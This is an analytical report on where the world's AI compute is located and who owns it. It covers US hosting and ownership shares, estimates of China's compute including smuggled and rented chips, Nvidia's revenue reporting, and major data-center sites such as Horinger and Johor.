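At $25,000 each, $3.2 billion would buy 128,000 H100s, or fewer after paying for the rest of the server and the smuggler's markup. That is at most a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled to China in total through 2025. It is also 0.6% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then, so errors of this kind cannot change the 72% figure for the United States much.

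Undeclared exports can distort the figure for Malaysia far more. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, Tom's Hardware reported. That month's exports were worth half of the imports China recorded from Malaysia over two years. Tom's Hardware described buyers rushing to get hardware ahead of a planned US export rule, and asked whether Malaysia was building its own cloud industry or passing the machines on. Taiwan's export records cannot settle this. Malaysia's could if exporters declared everything, but some exports go undeclared.

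In November 2026 Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with new US controls, according to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), which summarizes the Financial Times. Monthly imports by these countries should fall sharply in the next few months of data. A cumulative estimate will change much less, because the chips already in these countries will stay there.

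### Why Nvidia's revenue by country does not help

Nvidia's published breakdown of sales by country has never shown where its chips are. Until late 2025, the company assigned revenue to the country of the customer's billing address. Invoices often go to a regional office, which may be far from the data center. By billing address, Singapore accounted for $10.156 billion in the quarter to July 2025, or 22% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing*.

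In November 2025, Nvidia switched to reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, according to News Made Clear's *Did Singapore disappear from Nvidia's revenue table without explanation?* (2026). Nvidia's latest annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), covers the year to January 25, 2026 and is the first since the switch. It no longer lists Singapore separately in its revenue breakdown. But the Singapore operation's revenue from outside customers rose 72% in 2025 to $104 billion, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), which is based on Financial Times reporting.

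The $104 billion is more than twice what the billing basis would give if the July quarter was typical, because it counts all sales that passed through Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary. At $25,000 each, it would buy more than 4 million H100s, which is a fifth of all the AI compute sold in the world by the end of 2025 and far more than Singapore hosts.

The change looked suspicious to some because it came while Megaspeed was attracting attention. An audit expert quoted in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) called the timing "curious". John Reed Stark, a former lawyer at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, objected that the new breakdown does not show where Nvidia shipped the chips. He is right, but the old breakdown did not show that either.

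If an American cloud company orders GPUs through its Singapore office for a data center in Malaysia, the billing basis puts the sale in Singapore, the headquarters basis puts it in the United States, and customs officials record the hardware in Malaysia. The headquarters basis comes closer to measuring ownership, but it is imperfect because Nvidia also sells to server manufacturers. If Nvidia's direct customer is a Taiwanese manufacturer, the sale counts as Taiwanese even if the finished server goes to Texas.

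## Who owns the chips, and where do the owners run them?

American companies own more of the world's AI compute than the United States hosts, so some of their chips must be abroad. At the end of 2025, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's total at about 5 million H100e, nearly 4 million of it in TPUs. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

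The table divides the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The rows for the other four hyperscalers and for everyone else show what is left after subtracting the rest.

| Owner | H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.2 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 million | 5% |
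| Everyone else | 3.3 million | 17% |

### From sales to owners

Epoch AI divides its estimates of each designer's chip sales among the buyers. This is easy for chips with only one buyer. Epoch AI assigns every TPU through 2025 to Google, every Trainium to Amazon, and every Huawei Ascend to Chinese companies as a group. It leaves out the far smaller number of chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

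Nvidia's chips are hard to assign to owners because the company does not publish what each cloud company buys. It tells investors what share of its data-center revenue comes from the large cloud companies as a group, usually about half. Epoch AI uses outside analysts' figures to divide that half among them. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, and figures from Omdia, a research firm, imply 18%. Data-center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data-center revenue was about 21%. The same method gives Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

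Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the revenue:

Chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. With a share of 50% and a discount of 10%, the factor is 1.06, so Microsoft's 21% of revenue corresponds to about 22% of the chips Nvidia sold outside China.

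Most of the analysts' figures describe 2024, but about two-thirds of the world's stock was sold in 2025. For that year Epoch AI relied more on the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised the share to about 13%. The new figure is a judgment, but Nvidia's own disclosures establish the group's total fairly well, so an error in Meta's share would mostly attribute chips to the wrong American company.

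The estimate for CoreWeave has a firmer basis because the company publishes its capacity. It reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024, which works out to about 1,470 watts per chip for the H100s and H200s it had added that year. It reported 850 MW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the added power into a number of chips, assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. The estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. For xAI, Epoch AI used its own estimates of the two Colossus sites in Memphis.

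Like the sales estimates, the ownership estimates come with 90% ranges. Epoch AI notes that two companies' ranges can overlap even if one almost certainly owns more than the other, because a higher estimate of Nvidia's total sales would raise the estimates for both.

This section uses "owner" loosely. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI credits all of it to xAI. At Stargate Abilene, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips, while the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Counting all TPUs as Google's also stopped being accurate in 2026, after Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth for itself. None of this changes the national shares much, because nearly all of these companies are American.

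### Chips without a named owner

The 17% in the last row of the table belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not estimate separately or knows too little about. They include dozens of smaller neoclouds, companies that buy their own clusters, government laboratories, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

Some of these chips clearly have non-American owners. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that foreign governments support but private companies usually own. These projects brought in 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. If Nvidia sold about 8 million H100e that year, 15% would be 1.2 million, or 6% of the world's stock.

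This group also includes smuggled chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers got them through server manufacturers and small Asian cloud companies rather than the big named buyers. Its median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, which would be another 3%.

That leaves about 7% that could be American-owned, such as the chips of the neoclouds Lambda and Crusoe. The named American companies owned 78%, so the US ownership share was probably between 78% and 85%. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100e, the share could not have been much above 80%.

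### How much of the American stock is abroad?

Epoch AI's ownership data do not include locations, but comparing them with the trade records gives a rough answer:

US-owned compute abroad = US ownership share − US hosting share + foreign-owned compute in the United States

Trade records indicate that the United States hosted about 69% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Ignoring foreign-owned compute in the United States, US-owned compute abroad was therefore 9% to 16% of the world total. That is 1.8 to 3.2 million H100e, or 12% to 19% of everything American companies owned. Whatever foreign companies owned inside the United States would raise the amount of US-owned compute abroad by an equal amount.

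Small errors in the data could change these figures a lot, because they are small differences between large numbers. If the true hosting share were 74%, the low end would drop from 9% of world compute to 4%. Sales are also recorded before chips are delivered, and the most recent purchases went disproportionately to the United States, so the gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

Very little of this compute is likely to be in China. American companies would have to use Nvidia's downgraded chips in data centers there, and Epoch AI knows of no hyperscaler that has done so. Oracle serves Chinese customers, but reportedly from data centers outside China.

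### What Alphabet's accounts add

Company accounts provide a rough check. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists its long-lived assets in the United States separately from those in the rest of the world. These assets are its property and equipment, after depreciation, plus the value of its operating leases.

| Alphabet's long-lived assets | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Increase |
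|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $139.0 billion | $195.3 billion | $56.3 billion |
| International | $45.6 billion | $66.5 billion | $20.9 billion |
| International share | 25% | 25% | 27% |

If Google's chips were distributed like its assets, about 1.3 million of its 5 million H100e would be outside the United States. The foreign share of its assets held steady during a year of heavy spending on AI, so Google was building abroad as well as at home.

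But accelerators are a modest part of these figures, which also include offices, land, data-center buildings and ordinary servers. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPU chips in 2025, out of capital spending of about $90 billion. Alphabet's international assets grew by more than the TPU spending, so that growth is consistent with Google having put all of that year's TPUs abroad or none of them.

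Depreciation adds another distortion, because companies write off servers over a few years and buildings over decades. An old campus full of outdated machines can therefore still have a high book value. Google's newest TPUs also cost less than a third as much per H100e as Nvidia's B300s, so a billion dollars of Google's equipment can provide very different amounts of compute depending on the chips. The same approach would work even worse for Amazon, because a large minority of its capital spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

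The 25% is also too high to apply to every American owner. A quarter of all American-owned compute would be about 20% of the world's total. Trade records leave only about 21% for all countries other than the United States and China, and sovereign AI projects account for about 6%, so at most about 15% remains for American owners. Either Google is more international than the other owners, or it keeps a smaller share of its chips abroad than of its buildings. Some of the others are certainly less international; xAI, for example, has nearly all its chips in Memphis.

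### Data-center capacity and cloud regions

Other counts of data centers make the industry look more spread out. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts about half of the world's data-center capacity in the United States and a substantial part of the rest in China. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets* covers the data centers of 21 large cloud and internet companies in early 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 57% of the companies' combined capacity, and 17% of the combined capacity is in the two largest markets, Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing.

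These totals include the servers that store photographs and run web shops, which cloud companies have been installing around the world for two decades. The capacity that TechInsights tracks grew by 36% in a year, and by 71% in Texas, where many of the new AI sites are. The stock of AI compute grew faster, roughly tripling during 2025. Half is therefore probably a low estimate of the US share of AI compute.

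A cloud company's public price list can also show where it offers accelerators. Cloud companies divide their service into regions, each a group of linked data centers, and list the chips customers can rent in each one. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* (AI compute sovereignty), used this information for a census of nine providers with about 70% of the market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

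ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions offered AI accelerators. The United States had 26 of these, China 22 and the European Union 27, which leaves 57 for other countries. Thirty-three countries had at least one. In 24 of them customers could rent chips suitable for training, and in the other nine only chips for inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with any of these regions, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

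The United States had a fifth of the regions with accelerators, but hosts about 70% of the world's AI compute. Part of the difference arises because the census left out companies such as Meta and xAI. Most of it probably arises because the census counts a region once whether it has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that helped develop the method, acknowledges this limit in *The geography of AI compute*. Providers do not publish how many chips each region has.

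A newer version of the count has the same problem. The OECD now collects the data automatically for smaller areas called availability zones, and gives each zone the rank of the best chip it offers. The top rank includes both the A100 and the B300, although a B300 has about eight times the capacity of an A100.

Hawkins and her colleagues also asked who owned the data centers. If a country is sovereign only when a domestic company runs accelerators on its territory, then just the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. This result is partly due to the study's design, because all nine providers come from the United States, China or Europe, so no country elsewhere could have qualified. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may contribute a meaningful amount. The census is still good evidence that foreign companies run much of the AI cloud in most of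 these 33 countries, since its nine providers cover most of the market.

### Who operates the data centers outside the United States?

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked instead at individual projects in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They checked the sources by hand and found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

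For each project, the researchers looked for the operator, meaning the company that ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. A company that supplied only money or hardware did not count. Few projects had public chip counts, so the researchers weighted projects by announced investment.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
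| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (not Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but these were the large ones. Among projects with a known value, American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh.

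Foreign companies operated projects that made up about 49% of the investment, and domestic companies operated 15%. The operators of the rest are unknown. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign share at about 53% by adding the American and Chinese shares, but only about 1% of the investment was in projects that Chinese companies ran outside China, and the other 4% was domestic. Even if every unknown operator were domestic, local companies would run only about half of the projects by value, and at most 44% of AI projects. A government that counts all the data centers on its territory as its own is therefore likely to be wrong about at least half of them by value.

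The American share may be inflated. The search question mentioned partnerships with large companies. American cloud companies also announce their foreign investments with large round numbers, while many other projects had no published value and so were not counted in the share. China is also badly underrepresented. But some of the unknown operators are probably American. Among investments with a known operator, American companies had about 75%.

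The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024. The world has bought more than 80% of its AI compute since then, although the dataset's planned projects cover some of this growth.

A data center's operator does not always own the chips inside it. The list of default operators included Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers with their own machines. Cloud companies also sell arrangements that fall between foreign and domestic control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI that are marketed as giving customers more control over infrastructure and data. According to a summary in the trade publication CIO Dive, the paper found that customers gain more control over operations but become more dependent on the seller. Switching away from Nvidia, for example, would be expensive.

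Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute is either in the United States or in the hands of an American operator. Such an operator gives Washington a possible legal hold on machines abroad. They start with an estimate from Synergy Research Group that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and add 48% of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

But the 54% covers hyperscale data centers of all kinds, and the formula counts nearly half of China's data centers as run by American companies. Trade records are a better starting point for AI compute. They put 69% of it in the United States and about 21% outside both the United States and China at the end of 2025. If American companies operate 56% of that 21%, matching their share of the AI investment in the review, they operate 81% of all AI compute. If they operate 75% of it, matching their share among known operators,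 the total is 85%.

Both results fall within the 78% to 85% range for American ownership estimated from sales data. The agreement is reassuring because the ownership estimate uses neither trade records nor the review, but it is a weak test of the review's accuracy. The 69% on American soil makes up most of the total, so the two estimates would still agree if American companies operated anywhere from 43% to 76% of the compute in third countries.

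## How much AI compute does China have?

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because researchers count different things. At the end of 2025, China probably had 1.8 to 2 million H100 equivalents inside its borders, close to a tenth of the AI compute sold worldwide, and Chinese companies rented perhaps another million abroad.

| Share | What it counts | Unit | Includes smuggled chips? | Date |
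|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies own | H100e | No | End of 2025 |
| 10% | Chips that ended up in China | H100e | Probably some | 2022 to 2026 |
| 11.5% | Chips that Chinese companies own | Gigawatts | No | End of 2025 |
| 14% | Chips in China plus chips rented abroad | H100e | Yes | End of 2025 |
| 15% | Known clusters in China | 16-bit speed | If researchers found the cluster | Early 2025 |

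### Why the shares differ

The lowest figure, 5%, is Epoch AI's estimate of China's ownership share. It leaves out chips from smaller Chinese designers, smuggled chips and rented chips. The 10% figure is China's hosting share, which Epoch AI derives from trade records. Few foreign companies run AI chips in China, so the two shares should nearly match if they cover the same chips. Adding 200,000 H100e from the smaller designers and 660,000 smuggled H100e raises the ownership share to between 9% and 10%, close to the hosting share. Including rented chips raises the share China can access to about 14%.

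The choice of unit can double China's estimated share of AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI in Europe, gets about 5% in H100e and 11.5% in gigawatts from the same ownership data. Epoch AI bases the gigawatts on each chip's maximum sustained power draw, so inefficient chips count for more. The two percentages imply that Chinese-owned chips need about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's. The ratio is similar between two individual sites. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1,180 H100e per megawatt, and Huawei's data center at Horinger has about 480. Gigawatts are useful for planning power grids, but they overstate China's capacity to train AI.

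The 15% figure is the oldest and comes from the clusters dataset of Pilz and colleagues, which gives no more than 11% when measured in H100e. In November 2025, *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) still gave 15% as China's share of global compute, although Chinese companies' share had been falling as American companies bought compute faster.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. American companies own about 80% of the world's compute, so China's share would be under 4% of the total.

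### Adding up the supply

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026. It adds up chips from four sources.

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
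| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Chinese customers legally bought about 198,000 A100s before the first US export controls in October 2022. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed, until the United States restricted those too a year later. The H800s added 116,000 H100e. Chinese customers then bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100e. Legal purchases are the best documented of the four lines because the sellers are public companies, but they are also the line that H100e distorts most. If each H20 counted as a full H100, as it roughly should for generating text, the total for legal purchases would rise from 460,000 to 1.7 million.

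Huawei made 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e produced in China. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they add only 70,500 H100e because each is slow. Zakaria's figures for several small designers stop in mid-2025, so the count is probably a little low. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips, apparently in 2025 alone, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's cumulative total of about 2.4 million. ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Huawei's chips reach their advertised speed in practice.

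The range for the total is wider than it needs to be because it was calculated by adding the four low ends and the four high ends. The total would reach 4.8 million only if all four lines were at their maximum at once. If the errors are independent, a 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It estimates the number in two ways, one based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and the other on chips resold in China, since every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

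The first estimate adds up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that compute. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the second, Megaspeed, the cloud company that C4ADS investigated, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

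It is unclear how many of these chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment traces only $510 million of servers there, although it alleges that most of the others went there too. Epoch AI's model allows for none of Megaspeed's missing chips having reached China. Epoch AI discounted the allegations, then scaled up the remainder to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

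The estimate depends almost entirely on that 25% rate. Doubling the rate would halve the estimate, and the researchers consider rates from 10% to 80% plausible, though a footnote gives 60% as the upper end.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a range up to 2.3 million.

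The final figure is a weighted average of the two estimates. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the estimates have different sources of error. Both use several of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published range.

ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI's estimate either, because both groups built on a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That study estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. The two estimates differ mainly for 2025, where Epoch AI assumed more smuggling and a larger share of B200s and B300s. A single news story can also change these estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public. The $3.2 billion gap in Malaysian customs records is compatible with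 either group's total.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest category in ChinaTalk's count and the hardest to check. Zakaria listed known projects, assigned a range to each, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered projects. The largest project on the list was a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

The public contracts are much smaller than the estimated total. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips amount to 37,500 H100e, and it would take 27 such deals to reach ChinaTalk's median estimate.

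King estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e of American-designed compute. The lower figure is the sum of reported rentals, including some that have not started. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could offer on the open market after setting aside what the leading American labs use, though nobody suggests that Chinese companies rent all of it. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end, which is within ChinaTalk's range.

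Cloud companies could answer this question, but none of the four largest American providers would tell Zakaria what share of their compute serves Chinese firms. The US government apparently did not know. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was only beginning to map how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. These rentals were legal under US law as of May, so the companies had no need to hide them, but they were not required to report them.

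Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad should count in full toward China's compute. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. ChinaTalk suggests that long network delays between China and foreign data centers make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. This seems wrong, because training needs fast connections only among the chips in a cluster, and the engineers who start the job can be anywhere.

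### Working backwards from demand

A day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk published Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which bases its estimate on the work that Chinese AI systems do. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and he and Zakaria did not compare numbers until both had finished.

Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, so this requires 431,000. Training needs another 128,000, on the assumption that training clusters run for four months a year. That makes about 558,000 H100e. Corvino then divided by 20%, an estimate of how much of China's whole stock is working at any given moment:

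558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

The 20% figure is based on conversations and other people's guesses, and the total depends heavily on it. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The last step also appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests and training clusters that are unused for eight months of the year. About 271,000 is in use at any moment, made up of 237,000 for inference and a yearly average of about 34,000 for training. If that is 20% of the stock, the stock is about 1.4 million H100e, half of what Corvino reports.

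The agreement between the two articles is therefore weak evidence for the 2.8 million figure. Corvino's workload figures are more useful for setting a minimum, because China could hardly run all those workloads with much less than half a million H100e.

### The official total

China's National Data Administration, a government agency, reported that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" by the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's summary, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is 1,590 exaflops, or 1,590 billion billion operations per second. The figure means little without the length of the numbers being processed, which the English summary omits. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that the figure is for 16-bit numbers (FP16).

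An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, judging by the conversion in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and about half as many at 16 bits. So:

1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 0.99 × 10¹⁵ = 1.6 million H100e

Had the official figure been for 8-bit operations, the answer would have been 0.8 million, less than Chinese companies are known to have bought.

The 1.6 million fits the independent estimates well. ChinaTalk's three lines for chips inside China total 1.8 million, or 1.4 million without smuggled chips. The official figure covers computing power in use, so it should be somewhat lower than a count of chips acquired.

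The earlier official figures make this agreement less impressive. At the end of 2024, China had 90 exaflops of AI computing power out of a total of 280, according to the Fujian government (2025). The previous year's edition of the same report, the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gives that total at 32-bit precision. AI chips are many times slower at 32 bits than at lower precision, so the rise from 90 to 1,590 exaflops mostly reflects a change of unit. For 2024, the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur reported 725 exaflops, eight times the official number, as Gu described.

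Even the 16-bit figures grow suspiciously fast. Tao cites 788 exaflops for June 2025 and an IDC forecast of 1,037 by the end of the year. If both official figures are right, China added about 800,000 H100e in six months, while legal H20 sales had stopped. That is more than all the Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count. Some of the increase may come from older chips entering service, but officials probably also began counting facilities they had missed.

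The total has kept rising. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports capacity at the end of March 2026, equivalent to 1.9 million H100e if measured at 16 bits. An unsigned news item, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, implies about 2.5 million by July. Without a breakdown by chip or site, nobody outside the government can tell how much of this growth is new hardware.

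### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the few Chinese sites where outsiders can trace an estimate of compute from the buildings to the chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts the cooling equipment in purchased high-resolution satellite images of the campus. It excludes the northern zone, which has too little cooling for modern AI servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

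Three of the buildings were running by August 2026. In the images, the cooling fans have colored ghosts, which appear when the blades are turning, and there is water vapor over one of the towers. Epoch AI also reduced the power estimate, to 170 MW for the three buildings, because only about 76% of the racks in the area were reportedly in use.

The researchers inferred which chips each building holds from what Huawei was selling four months before it opened. They estimate that the campus has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The choice of chip is safer here than at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, because Huawei is unlikely to fill its flagship campus with a competitor's products. The 910Cs would be about 11% of all those sold by March 2026, which is plausible for a campus of this size.

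Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger had 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. Using Epoch AI's later figure for Colossus 2, the proportion is 5.5%. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-center hubs and found only two other sites likely to have as much compute as Horinger or slightly more.

It would take 22 campuses like Horinger to hold the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. Either the search missed many large sites, or most of China's chips are in smaller ones that satellite researchers rarely examine. The official report counts 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips each. Since 10,000 Ascend 910Cs are equivalent to only about 7,700 H100e, this count suggests that smaller sites hold much of the country's compute.

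Epoch AI published Horinger's location, the dates and a spreadsheet, so outsiders can recount the cooling towers and dispute the assumptions about chips. The Chinese entries in its older clusters dataset are anonymized, so nobody outside Epoch AI can look for duplicates, check whether a listed cluster was ever built, or find out whether a newly discovered site is already included. Federal Reserve staff, who used that dataset, could only tell readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, and they left China out of their chart of planned clusters. Because the dataset also missed most American compute, China's actual share could be lower than the dataset shows.

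### Estimates from late 2026

The newest overall estimate comes from IFP, a Washington think tank. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026) reports that IFP put China's access at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad. If the world had bought about 39 million H100e by then, China had access to 12% of them, including the 9% (3.6 million) inside the country.

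This would mean the compute inside China had roughly doubled since the end of 2025. Huawei cannot have supplied most of the increase. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. If Nvidia accounted for about 60% of the 19 million H100e sold worldwide, Huawei's share comes to less than half a million H100e in nine months. The other 1.2 million or so would have to be imports, smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers, unless IFP began with a higher total for 2025. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong could account for half of that 1.2 million if IFP counted them.

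More chips may also have been smuggled. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* in December that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At the power use of CoreWeave's data centers, this would be about 1 million H100e if the chips were all H100s and 1.8 million if they were all B200s. The total would be higher if the 1.5 GW covers only the chips and not the servers around them. Even the lowest figure is well above Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025, though the 1.5 GW figure covers nearly another year of smuggling.

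IFP forecast that China would have access to 8.8 million H100e in 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. It made this forecast before November, when the US government moved against both smuggling and offshore rentals (Parekh 2026, *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). If the new restrictions work, the rented part could shrink rather than grow.

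## Where is the compute outside the United States and China?

About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, according to trade records. If that share applies to the 31 million H100e sold by June 2026, the other countries had about 5.6 million H100e. Companies and governments have announced several times as much for the next few years, and rankings often combine existing and announced compute, as TRG Datacenters did for the UAE. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and separates operating sites from unfinished ones.

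| Site | Status | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Operating | 473 | 584,000 |
| CoreWeave, Norway | Operating | 42 | 51,000 |
| Firmus Southgate, Melbourne | Operating (estimated) | 41 | 46,000 |
| Narvik, Norway | Due late 2026 | 92 | 265,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | Due December 2026 | 200 | 253,000 |
| Stargate UAE, at 1 GW | Due early 2028 | 1,000 | 2,021,000 |

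The three operating sites have about 680,000 H100e, an eighth of what trade records attribute to these countries.

### Southeast Asia

The biggest known site is in Johor, the Malaysian state across a strait from Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts the campus at 584,000 H100e, about seven times Huawei's Horinger. Builders began clearing the land in June 2023. Two buildings were running by the end of 2024, and by January 2026 there were six, with a total of 282,000 H100e. The last four looked mostly complete in April, and Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity. More than half of the 584,000 is therefore a projection from how those four buildings looked in April.

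Johor has many other data centers, but the figures for them cover every kind of server. *柔佛数据中心在运容量亚太第一* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a count by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that put Johor's IT capacity in the first half of 2026 at 1,110 MW in operation, 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned. According to the article, Johor ranks first in the Asia-Pacific region only if unfinished and planned capacity is included, although the headline says it leads in operating capacity. If all 1,110 MW had powered AI chips as efficient as Nusajaya's, Johor would have had 1.4 million H100e, but the true figure was probably well below that.

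Permits are an even worse guide to what is running. The Malaysian utility TNB had approved 59 data-center projects totaling 8.3 GW and connected 4.5 GW of that, but the data centers were drawing only 1.054 GW.

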